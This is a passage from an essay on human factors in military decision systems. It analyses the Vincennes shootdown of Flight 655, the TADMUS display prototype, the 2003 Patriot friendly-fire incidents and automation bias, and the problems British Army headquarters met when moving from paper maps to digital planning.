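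Fogarty never found a certain explanation. He thought the coordinator might have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or might have swapped the range and altitude on his readout. A range closing through 12, 11 and 10 miles would sound like a descent through 12,000, 11,000 and 10,000 feet, and the coordinator did remember the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. At least one crew member who remembered 7,800 feet, the supervisor of the ship's air controllers, had seen that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling. That reading cannot account for reports of a descent before the launch.

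### What the displays contributed

Four flat screens, each 42 inches square, stood in front of the senior officers. They used the symbols of the Naval Tactical Data System and could carry a typed label such as "F-14", but they could not show altitude. To find an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select its track and read the number off a small display on the console, next to the speed, range and transponder code. No arrow or graph showed whether the altitude was rising, so the operator had to remember an earlier value and subtract, possibly after looking at several other aircraft.

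Rogers learned the altitude by voice, because he had his screen set to the gunboats and did not normally use his own readout, which he considered his operators better trained to read. Lustig had a readout in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. A single look would have shown one altitude and not a trend, but an altitude above 12,000 feet would have contradicted a report that the aircraft was diving from 11,000. Lustig explained that he had worked with the operators before and "had no reason to doubt them".

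The F-14 label came from a separate device for querying aircraft transponders. It displayed replies from a range window that the operator set by hand, and the window did not follow the selected aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. At around 300 knots, the airliner would have flown seven or eight miles in that time, while the window stayed near the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals much further than normal, so the device probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the runway, which the supervisor attributed to the airliner. Nobody has identified that aircraft. Aegis also queried transponders automatically and matched each reply to a track, and for Flight 655 it recorded only the airliner's own code, 6760.

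So people misidentified the aircraft, whereas in 2003 the Patriot batteries' software classified friendly aircraft as missiles. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false label made much difference. He argued that without it the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the local order to assume that every aircraft from Iran was hostile may have mattered more than the misread code.

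The change of track number caused a different problem, because at 06:51 a British destroyer on the data link reused the discarded number, 4474, for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then typed in 4474 expecting the airliner would have got the strike aircraft's data. Fogarty ruled out a crossover on the data link, since the system never gave two aircraft the number 4131 at once, but a person could still have used the old number. The tapes show that an operator on *Vincennes* selected 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 and 450 knots, about 65 knots too fast. The similar speeds suggest that the strike aircraft's data may have been mistaken for the airliner's, but this cannot explain the coordinator's last reports, because 4474 had disappeared from the system before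 he began to report a descent.

The firing controls confused people too. The air-defence coordinator had to press a button marked for the Standard missile, but he pressed "engage" or "assign" instead. Aegis displayed "select weapon", and he pressed the wrong button again, five times in all. Another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, but the requests failed because the coordinator had not finished his own steps. The coordinator found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. These errors did not cause the shooting, but they must have distracted the officer who would normally have checked the reports.

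### Operator error or a bad display

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that no one had been negligent. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed, helped Fogarty explain the crew's errors. In this explanation, the tactical information coordinator became convinced that the track was an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

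The title of Time's *blaming men not machines* summed up the leaked findings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the inquiry faulted Lustig for passing on information without properly verifying it. Crist had issued an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered him to withdraw it. The reviewers also disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away could have attacked even while climbing.

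Crowe had repeated the crew's mistake in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his first account, in which the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its air corridor, with Fogarty's findings. Yet when Crowe reviewed the report, he went further than Fogarty in criticising the screens. After seeing a reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up, he wrote that a captain should be able to pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between displays.

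Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, researchers working for the Navy, later made a stronger case against the display. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (1996), they argue that the climb went unnoticed because the console did not show a track's past altitudes. They also cite Gruner, who wrote in the US Naval Institute's journal that the system supplied data faster than people could absorb it. A panel of psychologists had told Congress that the shooting involved "predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress", made worse by complex technology.

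These explanations are compatible. An operator who expects an attack can more easily imagine one if he must work out the altitude trend from memory. But the missing trend cannot fully explain the errors, because people also reported or remembered altitudes thousands of feet too low even though the correct figure was on their consoles. The captain of *Sides* saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, but his case shows that a crew could judge the situation correctly with the equipment of the time. An altitude arrow on a console might not have helped Lustig, who did not look at his readout, but one next to the "F-14" label on the large screen would have been harder to miss.

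### The TADMUS prototype

The losses on *Stark* and the shooting down of Flight 655 led the Navy to set up the research programme Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It began by measuring how experienced officers performed with existing displays. Hutchins and colleagues put six pairs of officers, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention. The teams averaged 14 tactically significant errors and took about half the actions the rules of engagement required. They forgot whether they had warned an aircraft and how it had responded. In baseline tests, teams also confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending, an error also made aboard *Vincennes*.

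The researchers also studied how officers decide. In 14 real incidents, officers had reached about 87% of their assessments by recognising a familiar pattern, and the rest by building a story to explain conflicting evidence. They almost never compared a list of options. The prototype therefore had panels for quick recognition and for working through contradictory evidence. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six:

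1. The track summary gave the selected track's range, course, speed and altitude, with clear labels, and the software's judgment of whether it was a threat.
2. The track history plotted altitude against distance from the ship, with the reach of both sides' weapons drawn around them. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line sloping upwards.
3. The response manager showed each required action, such as a warning, as a bar covering the distances at which it would be useful. A pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached, and colours distinguished completed actions from those still to do.
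4. The basis for assessment listed the evidence for and against the threat judgment, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it.
5. The comparison to normal values used coloured squares to show which readings fitted a known type of threat, which did not, and which were missing.
6. The priority list ranked the tracks that needed attention and showed the latest alert for each.

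The officers could still see the raw data, and the software did not recommend whether to fire. During an attack, an officer might have only a minute to read the top three panels. With more time, the lower panels could draw the officer's attention to evidence against the favoured explanation. For Flight 655, that evidence would have included the aircraft's climb and the lack of fighter radar emissions, although F-14s could also fly with their radar off.

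### Testing crews with and without it

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested the prototype with eight experienced command teams. Each team did two scenarios with simulated versions of its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

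Observers checked once a minute whether the two officers were using the prototype, and found them using it in 66% of the checks on average. The officers used the track summary, track history and response manager most. The researchers also measured awareness directly by asking the teams at set moments which tracks mattered most and comparing their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious.

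Experts also scored the teams' actions against the rules of engagement. With the prototype, teams were significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, but they did not issue more warnings or aim fire-control radar at more aircraft than without it. Some of the experts argued that these provocative steps were a poor measure of performance, since an officer with a good picture of the situation might sensibly wait.

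The officers talked less when they had the prototype. Messages passing on sensor data fell significantly, which makes sense if people could read the data themselves. According to the paper's abstract, messages to clarify the situation also fell significantly, but the detailed results show no overall difference in their number. A smaller share of them concerned speed, altitude and electronic signals. Teams asked just as often where a track was, because the prototype was not linked to the map. Officers rated the prototype 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use.

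The results suggest that better displays help experienced officers find danger sooner, but they are much weaker evidence that displays prevent the error that started the programme, firing on a neutral aircraft. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams made that mistake with and without the prototype, and a display that prompts quicker defence could in principle make it more likely. Officers did think the basis-for-assessment panel would help prevent it. The sample of eight teams was also small, the designers were testing their own product, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the individual panels.

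It also did not test the paper's revised prototype, which had its own map and an arrow showing whether each selected track was climbing, level or descending. The designers dropped the comparison panel because officers had disliked it and had not used it as intended. They were still testing the new version when they wrote the paper.

### What reached the fleet

In 1988 Fogarty asked the Navy to consider changing the large screens to show altitude, and to find a way for the transponder window to follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Secretary of Defense approved Fogarty's report that August, but Fogarty had recommended only that the Navy study changes.

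The TADMUS prototype was still a research tool in 1998. Two years earlier, Morrison and colleagues had described follow-on projects, including better links with shipboard data systems, but named no ship that carried the prototype. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to combine the displays with training in the programme's last phase, which they expected to produce guidelines and material for further development. Schmorrow was still evaluating the prototype system in September 1998, in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*.

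## Patriot missile batteries and friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Patriot crews had a false missile on their screens, and the Army had trained them to believe what the screens showed. The *Vincennes* crew, in contrast, had misread an aircraft that their computer was tracking correctly.

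### How a battery classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the operators, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The system can attack aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. In Iraq, its only assigned job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

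The computer classifies each track by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query, and operators see the result as a symbol. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. These modes are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

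John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, gives the history of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Early studies, including Hawley's, found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came out of the war confident in it. Hawley mainly objects that the mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement without taking over completely.

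### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles picks up the Tornado.
2. The Tornado starts its descent, and its flight path now fits the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
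3. The symbol on the crew's screen shows an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The battery sends an IFF query and gets no answer.
5. The crew, who have about a minute to decide, launch a missile. It hits the Tornado at 17,938 feet and kills both airmen instantly.

The Cove's *Lessons learned*, an Australian Army article, puts the time between the classification and the Tornado's destruction at three minutes. The two figures may be compatible, since the longer one includes the missile's flight and perhaps the IFF check. Either way, the board thought waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

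The crew had followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense". An early account in Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), relayed a report that the Tornado had not re-entered Kuwait through the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The RAF board later found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that it might have taken a different route if the procedures had taken into account where the Patriots were and how far they could shoot.

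### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot damaged the radar with an anti-radiation missile, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, an official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

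The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar was American. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot, who complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad they had one radar fewer. His remark suggests that aircrew had come to see Patriot as a threat, though it doesn't show what the pilot who fired was thinking. Much like the crew who shot down the Tornado, that pilot had an electronic signal that looked hostile and little time to find out whose it was.

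### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone switched them back to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In Hawley's account, the tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted the batteries to prepare and wait for a decision, but he did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. With a missile track already in the system, a ready launcher would fire at once. Patriot fire destroyed the F/A-18 and killed White.

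The safeguard had therefore turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. An interface that warned the director "ready means fire" might have prevented the mistake, but only if he had time to read the warning.

Accounts differ on what the operators mistook for a missile. Central Command concluded that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for one, according to a Washington Post story archived by the AI Incident Database. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a track where there was no missile. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Stricter classification rules might have helped if Central Command is right. On Hawley's account, the system needed a better way to reject false echoes, and the second battery's report may not have been independent confirmation, since the same interference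 could have produced both reports.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. But NBC News reported that the investigation had found violations of procedure.

### Rules, transponders and missing links

Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available around the world. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. With narrower criteria, however, a battery might fail to recognise a weapon that nobody knew Iraq possessed. The board also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

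A working transponder would have prevented the shooting. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, passed its check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Mode 1 might have failed along with Mode 4, and the board said only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

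The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war generally, as it had in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the will and the money to fix it.

Poor communications left the crew with little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. The missing equipment was only part of the problem. Navy ships had shared tracks by data link since the 1960s, but the Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft still could not reliably match their tracks or combine their information, and that a Patriot battery could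 be "very much alone".

In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) argues for studying how such parts interact instead of looking for the one that failed. The Tornado case suits this approach well because the aircraft's crew followed their flight procedures and the Patriot crew followed their rules, but neither set of rules allowed for a transponder that had failed without alerting anyone.

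### Why a tiny error rate was enough

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier will mistake some friendly aircraft for missiles.

Here is an example with invented rates. Suppose that each of the 41,000 flights passes within view of five batteries, which makes 205,000 sightings. Suppose also that the computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 100,000 sightings, and correctly detects 99% of real missiles. Then

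false missile tracks = 205,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 2

real missile tracks = 9 × 0.99 ≈ 9

Of about 11 "missiles" on the screens, two are friendly aircraft. The computer has classified friendly aircraft correctly 99.999% of the time, but there is still almost a one-in-five chance that a given missile symbol is wrong. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

| Errors per friendly sighting | Enemy missiles | False missile tracks | Real missile tracks | Share of missile tracks that are friendly |
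|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 20 | 9 | 70% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 2 | 891 | 0.2% |

Designers built the automatic mode for the sort of attack in the last row. With 900 missiles coming in, a crew that believes every symbol will almost always be right. The same crew with the same software is much more dangerous in a war with nine missiles. Hawley counts 11 engagements in 2003, two of them against friendly aircraft. That is close to the first row only because the example's error rate was chosen to give that sort of result.

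The error rate also depends on transponders. A rate of one in 100,000 could result if one sighting in 1,000 had a missile-like flight path and one in 100 of those got no IFF reply. If one in ten of those got no reply, ten times as many sightings would be misclassified as missiles. This calculation is too simple because it treats the two failures as independent for each sighting, whereas an aircraft with a dead transponder answers none of the batteries it passes.

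The example also suggests why crews trusted the system. With two false tracks spread over 60 batteries, only about one crew in 30 would see one during the whole war. The other crews would have no reason from their own experience to doubt the computer. The few that did see a false track would see it marked with the same symbol as a real missile.

### Crews as monitors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

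Hawley, Mares and Giammanco concluded that the Army had changed the operators' job without preparing them for the new one. *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) describes switching Patriot to automatic as handing control to the computer. The operators become monitors and have the same difficulty taking back control that Bainbridge had described in industrial plants. Automation can also reduce how often crew members talk to one another, so they may be out of practice at working together when they suddenly need to.

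Training made this worse. Instructors taught crews facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but spent much less time on how to decide what to do in a particular situation. An Army board of inquiry criticised this as "rote drills". A drill like "if you see this symbol, do that" works only when the symbol is right, so an operator who follows it can't correct the computer when it is wrong. The RAF board had found much the same. The crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but they had learned to fire early and trust the system, and had learned little about false alarms.

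*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Army board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. It cites estimates that becoming expert at a complex job takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice, the lower figure being about two years of full-time work. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army instead cut training and put less experienced people in the crews.

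The laboratory investigated after the event and ran no experiment to show how many of these mistakes better training would have prevented. Hawley also had a stake in the answer, because he had written the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992 and nobody had acted on it. Still, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war, and the British findings did not depend on him.

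The researchers wanted firing decisions to come from conscious reasoning rather than automation bias. The formal requirement was "positive human control", a forerunner of the standard in current weapons policy, but nobody had clearly defined the term. According to Hawley, officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console.

### The case for automatic fire

A person may be too slow to stop a ballistic missile. Suppose one approaches at 1.5 kilometres a second, the radar detects it 100 kilometres away, and the battery has to launch before it comes within 60 kilometres. The missile covers those 40 kilometres in about 27 seconds, less than half the time the Tornado's attackers had. If four arrive together, an operator who handles them one at a time has less than seven seconds for each. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that ballistic-missile engagements are too fast and complex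 for a person to approve every step. He warns that in a mass attack, operators who trust the system too little could also get people killed.

In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. They were slower than many missiles and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, but planners were worried about chemical warheads, so a miss might have done great harm.

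This argument is much stronger for the automatic mode against ballistic missiles than for the decision to shoot at the Tornado. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, which might have been enough to telephone someone with a better air picture. But the computer classifies the targets, so a track it wrongly classifies as a ballistic missile gets the fast response meant for a real one.

### What changed afterwards

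The quickest remedy was to take the decision to fire away from the crews. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing even in self-defence without its specific permission. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries did not fire again, and luckily no more missiles came. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

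The British changes dealt mainly with the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted an IFF exchange after take-off to confirm that every aircraft's transponder worked, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said work on the recommendations was under way.

The Defense Science Board wanted repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better links between air-defence systems. It also called for changes to Patriot's software and displays to give operators more control over engagements, and for training exercises that would surprise the crews. Corridors and better transponders would reduce the number of false missiles, but more control would help operators only if they could recognise the ones that remained.

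By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight to the firing process, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to question a classification. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

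The Army has also decided to put its missile-defence units on one command system, starting with Patriot and the longer-range THAAD, according to Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*. That should leave single batteries less isolated.

Friendly fire has continued with other crews and systems. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Investigators found that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness", and they blamed failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

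## Replacing paper maps in army headquarters

Warships had computer consoles by the early 1960s, but British Army headquarters still planned battles on paper maps in the 2000s. A field headquarters has to pack up and move, and its radios carry far less data than an office network. Its staff also had a paper planning method that worked. When the Army began trying out a digital replacement, human factors researchers from Brunel University watched headquarters staff work with both paper and the digital system.

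### A two-hour plan on paper

*Ergonomic Challenges for Digitization* (Stanton, Walker and colleagues, 2010) describes an exercise in Germany in which an enemy assault team had parachuted into a battle group's area. A battle group commands several companies and takes its orders from a brigade. The staff had from 1 pm to 3 pm to plan how to defeat the parachutists. They used the Combat Estimate, the British Army's standard planning method, which has seven questions. The chief of staff drew up a timetable on a flip chart that allowed about 17 minutes for each question.

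1. *What is the enemy doing and why?* An engineer and an intelligence officer laid a transparent sheet over the map and marked forests, rivers and the enemy's likely routes. Translucent stickers showed where the enemy probably was.
2. *What have I been told to do and why?* Meanwhile, the chief of staff went through the brigade's orders line by line and wrote the resulting tasks on a whiteboard. A clerk typed up the questions that only the brigade could answer, and the staff sent them by radio.
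3. *What effects do I want to have on the enemy?* The commander drew seven on a flip chart. Two of them were "screens" to stop enemy forces in the west from coming to the parachutists' aid.
4. *Where can I best achieve each effect?* The commander and chief of staff sketched three courses of action, or candidate plans, and chose one. In about 15 minutes the engineer put the commander's effects on a map overlay, marking areas to watch, areas to attack, and points where someone would have to make a decision.
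5. *What resources do I need?* The engineer listed each area on a flip chart with its purpose and the unit responsible.
6. *When and where does each action happen?* The staff moved the units across the map from start to finish and wrote the timing problems on a whiteboard.
7. *What control measures do I need?* The commander drew five lines on an overlay to keep artillery fire off the advancing troops.

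The staff finished on time and had no trouble moving work between the maps, boards and charts, which covered every surface and let everyone see the whole plan. An officer could correct the plan with a cloth and a pen, and anyone looking at the map saw the correction. People at the edge of the room could follow the work, and sometimes one of them overheard a discussion or read a board and pointed out a false assumption. Copying also helped, because writing out which unit would do what in each area made the engineer check that the overlay made sense.

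Stanton and colleagues observed a single exercise and did not assess whether the plan was good. A finished paper overlay is in one place, so somebody has to carry a copy to other units or describe it over the radio. During a battle, the stickers on the map are only as current as the last report that someone heard and acted on.

### The same work in software

The digital system combined electronic maps, planning tools, messaging and secure voice radio with a live display of unit positions. In a promotional film quoted in *Distributed Situation Awareness* (Salmon, 2008), its backers promised better situational awareness and faster decisions.

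To find out what the software asked of its users, the researchers used hierarchical task analysis. The analyst breaks a goal into smaller goals and keeps going until only single actions remain, with a rule at each stage for the order in which to do them. An extract in Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2009), *Decisions, decisions….and even more decisions*, covers the first of the seven questions. The staff still had to assess the ground and the enemy, but now they also had to complete a report in the software. One small part of that report was a weather overlay, on which an officer added an area of high or low pressure as follows:

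1. Find the area on the map.
2. Click the button for pressure systems.
3. Click the point on the map.
4. Hold down the control key and right-click the pressure-system icon.
5. Check the screen.

The officer repeated these steps for every pressure system, then for turbulence, icing, storms and rain. With a grease pencil, the officer would have just drawn each symbol. The digital overlay does have an advantage, because the staff can send it to many headquarters at once without anyone redrawing it. But the recipients get most of that benefit, while the officer with the mouse has to do the extra work within 17 minutes.

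A task analysis can also help predict mistakes, since an analyst can ask at each step what a user might do wrong. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2012), in *Task and error analysis for battlefield technology evaluation*, did this for a battle management system on a field trial and found a range of errors that the design encouraged. The hardware also caused trouble, because users who wanted another screen had to add another terminal with its own input devices. Stanton, Jenkins and colleagues, in *SCADA Analysis*, expected people to mix up the devices frequently and to suffer discomfort from shifting position to reach both sets.

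### What planners had to think about

In July and September 2006, Salmon and his colleagues watched two exercises at the Land Warfare Centre in Warminster, where 11 participants worked through the seven questions on the new system. The researchers interviewed the participants after each question and drew a network of the concepts they had used, such as "enemy", "terrain" and "time", with lines joining related concepts. An earlier study had produced similar networks for planning on paper. The table gives the number of concepts in each network.

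| Question | Paper | Digital, first exercise | Digital, second exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enemy and ground | 12 | 66 | 68 |
| 2. Own task | 22 | 19 | 38 |
| 3. Effects on the enemy | 22 | 34 | 51 |
| 4. Where to act | 28 | 67 | 58 |
| 5. Resources | 19 | 54 | 53 |
| 6. Timing | 35 | 44 | 63 |
| 7. Control measures | 35 | 39 | 47 |

The columns total 173, 323 and 378, so planners seem to have had about twice as much to think about with the software. That is probably an overestimate. Salmon notes that the team had more detailed interviews and transcripts for the digital exercises, which would produce bigger networks even if the work had been the same. Counting concepts also doesn't measure effort, because some take a moment's thought and others take ten minutes.

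Many of the extra concepts concerned the software's own features, such as drawing tools and overlay viewers. In the second exercise, the concepts used in planning a battle included "screen", "resolution" and "zoom". One planner explained that after zooming in, "you lose the actual picture of the ground", while zooming out far enough to see its shape hid the detail.

A paper map one metre wide at a scale of 1:50,000 covers 50 kilometres of ground. A screen 40 centimetres wide covers only 20 kilometres at that scale. To fit in all 50, the software has to shrink the map to 1:125,000, which makes small features difficult to make out. With the paper map, an officer can step back to see the whole area and lean in to read the name of a village without losing track of where it is.

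### Late positions in the 2007 field trial

The Army held a more realistic test in November 2007. For three weeks, a complete division, brigade and battle group planned and fought simulated battles with the system while six researchers observed in the brigade and battle group headquarters. The staff kept going back to paper maps to assess the ground and hold briefings, and they usually chose courses of action from flip charts and acetate overlays. The software had every tool they needed for the seven questions, but the tools were awkward, and some planning products took far longer than normal to make. Salmon concluded that the system had significantly lengthened planning, but he gives no timings, and no matched headquarters planned the same battle on paper for comparison.

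The live map caused worse problems once the fighting started. Some positions were wrong, and others often reached the map up to 20 minutes late because the radio network had limited capacity and gave priority to voice, so position reports had to wait while people were talking. A vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes.

In one battle the map showed a group armed with Javelin anti-tank missiles ahead of the reconnaissance troops it was supposed to be following. The chief of staff suggested ordering the group back. He and the operations officer argued about whether the position was correct, wrong or out of date before the chief of staff checked by radio. The group was where the plan said it should be, so ordering it back would have moved a correctly placed unit. The operations officer then found a second Javelin symbol on the map and had to work out which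 of the two was real. Salmon and colleagues saw many similar incidents.

The British staff learned not to trust their screens, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who had trusted theirs too much. *User Trust in New Battle Management Technology* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2018) treats such mistrust as a threat to situational awareness. The staff's mistrust was also reasonable, given what they had seen. But voice calls had priority over the position reports, so radioing to check a position presumably put the map on their screens further out of date. The staff fell back on a paper map with movable stickers, which they updated from what they heard on the radio.

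Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2010), in *From the 6 Ps of planning to the 4 Ds of digitization*, analysed more than 3,000 communications from a live field study of brigade and battle group headquarters. Voice radio, which bypassed the digital interface, was better for turning raw data into useful information. When people did rely on the interface, they made heavy use of a very simple communications function, in ways nobody had anticipated.

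Some of these difficulties might have faded with practice, since many users did not know what the system could do or how to use it. The radios' limited capacity and the small screens would have remained problems. Salmon also credits the system with sending plans quickly over long distances, reaching many recipients with one message, and keeping a record of what people had sent, all of which paper does badly.

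### Whether everyone needs the same picture

Salmon argues that specialists need "compatible" awareness of a battle, meaning that their understandings fit together without being identical. An engineer looking at a river considers how it will slow vehicles down, while an intelligence officer considers where the enemy will cross. Salmon disputes the view of military network supporters, who expected that sharing more information would give everyone the same understanding and that units would then coordinate with less direction from above. The British system gave every user the same displays and tools, so each specialist had to search for the relevant ones. Salmon wanted designers to tailor the system to each role.

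People do not necessarily use information just because it is on the network. In 2006 Salmon observed an experiment in which 132 people in eight countries ran a simulated coalition headquarters. One group maintained a store of knowledge for the rest. On 3 March the other groups made no use of 40 of its items. By 9 March that number had fallen to 21, and the number of items used by at least three groups had risen from 2 to 20. Salmon took these figures from what the groups mentioned at daily briefings, so they leave out any use that went unmentioned. Still, the groups seem to have needed days to begin using information that was available to all of them from the start.

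Tailoring is more useful on a screen than it was on the paper map that everyone in a headquarters shared. An officer can easily ignore half of a wall map, but irrelevant menus get in the way of the relevant ones. However, an engineer whose screen shows only engineering information is less likely to catch an intelligence officer's mistake. The bystander in Germany could spot a false assumption only because the boards showed other people's work. A sensible compromise might be to tailor the tools and let everyone in the headquarters see the plan.

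### Designing for the people who use it

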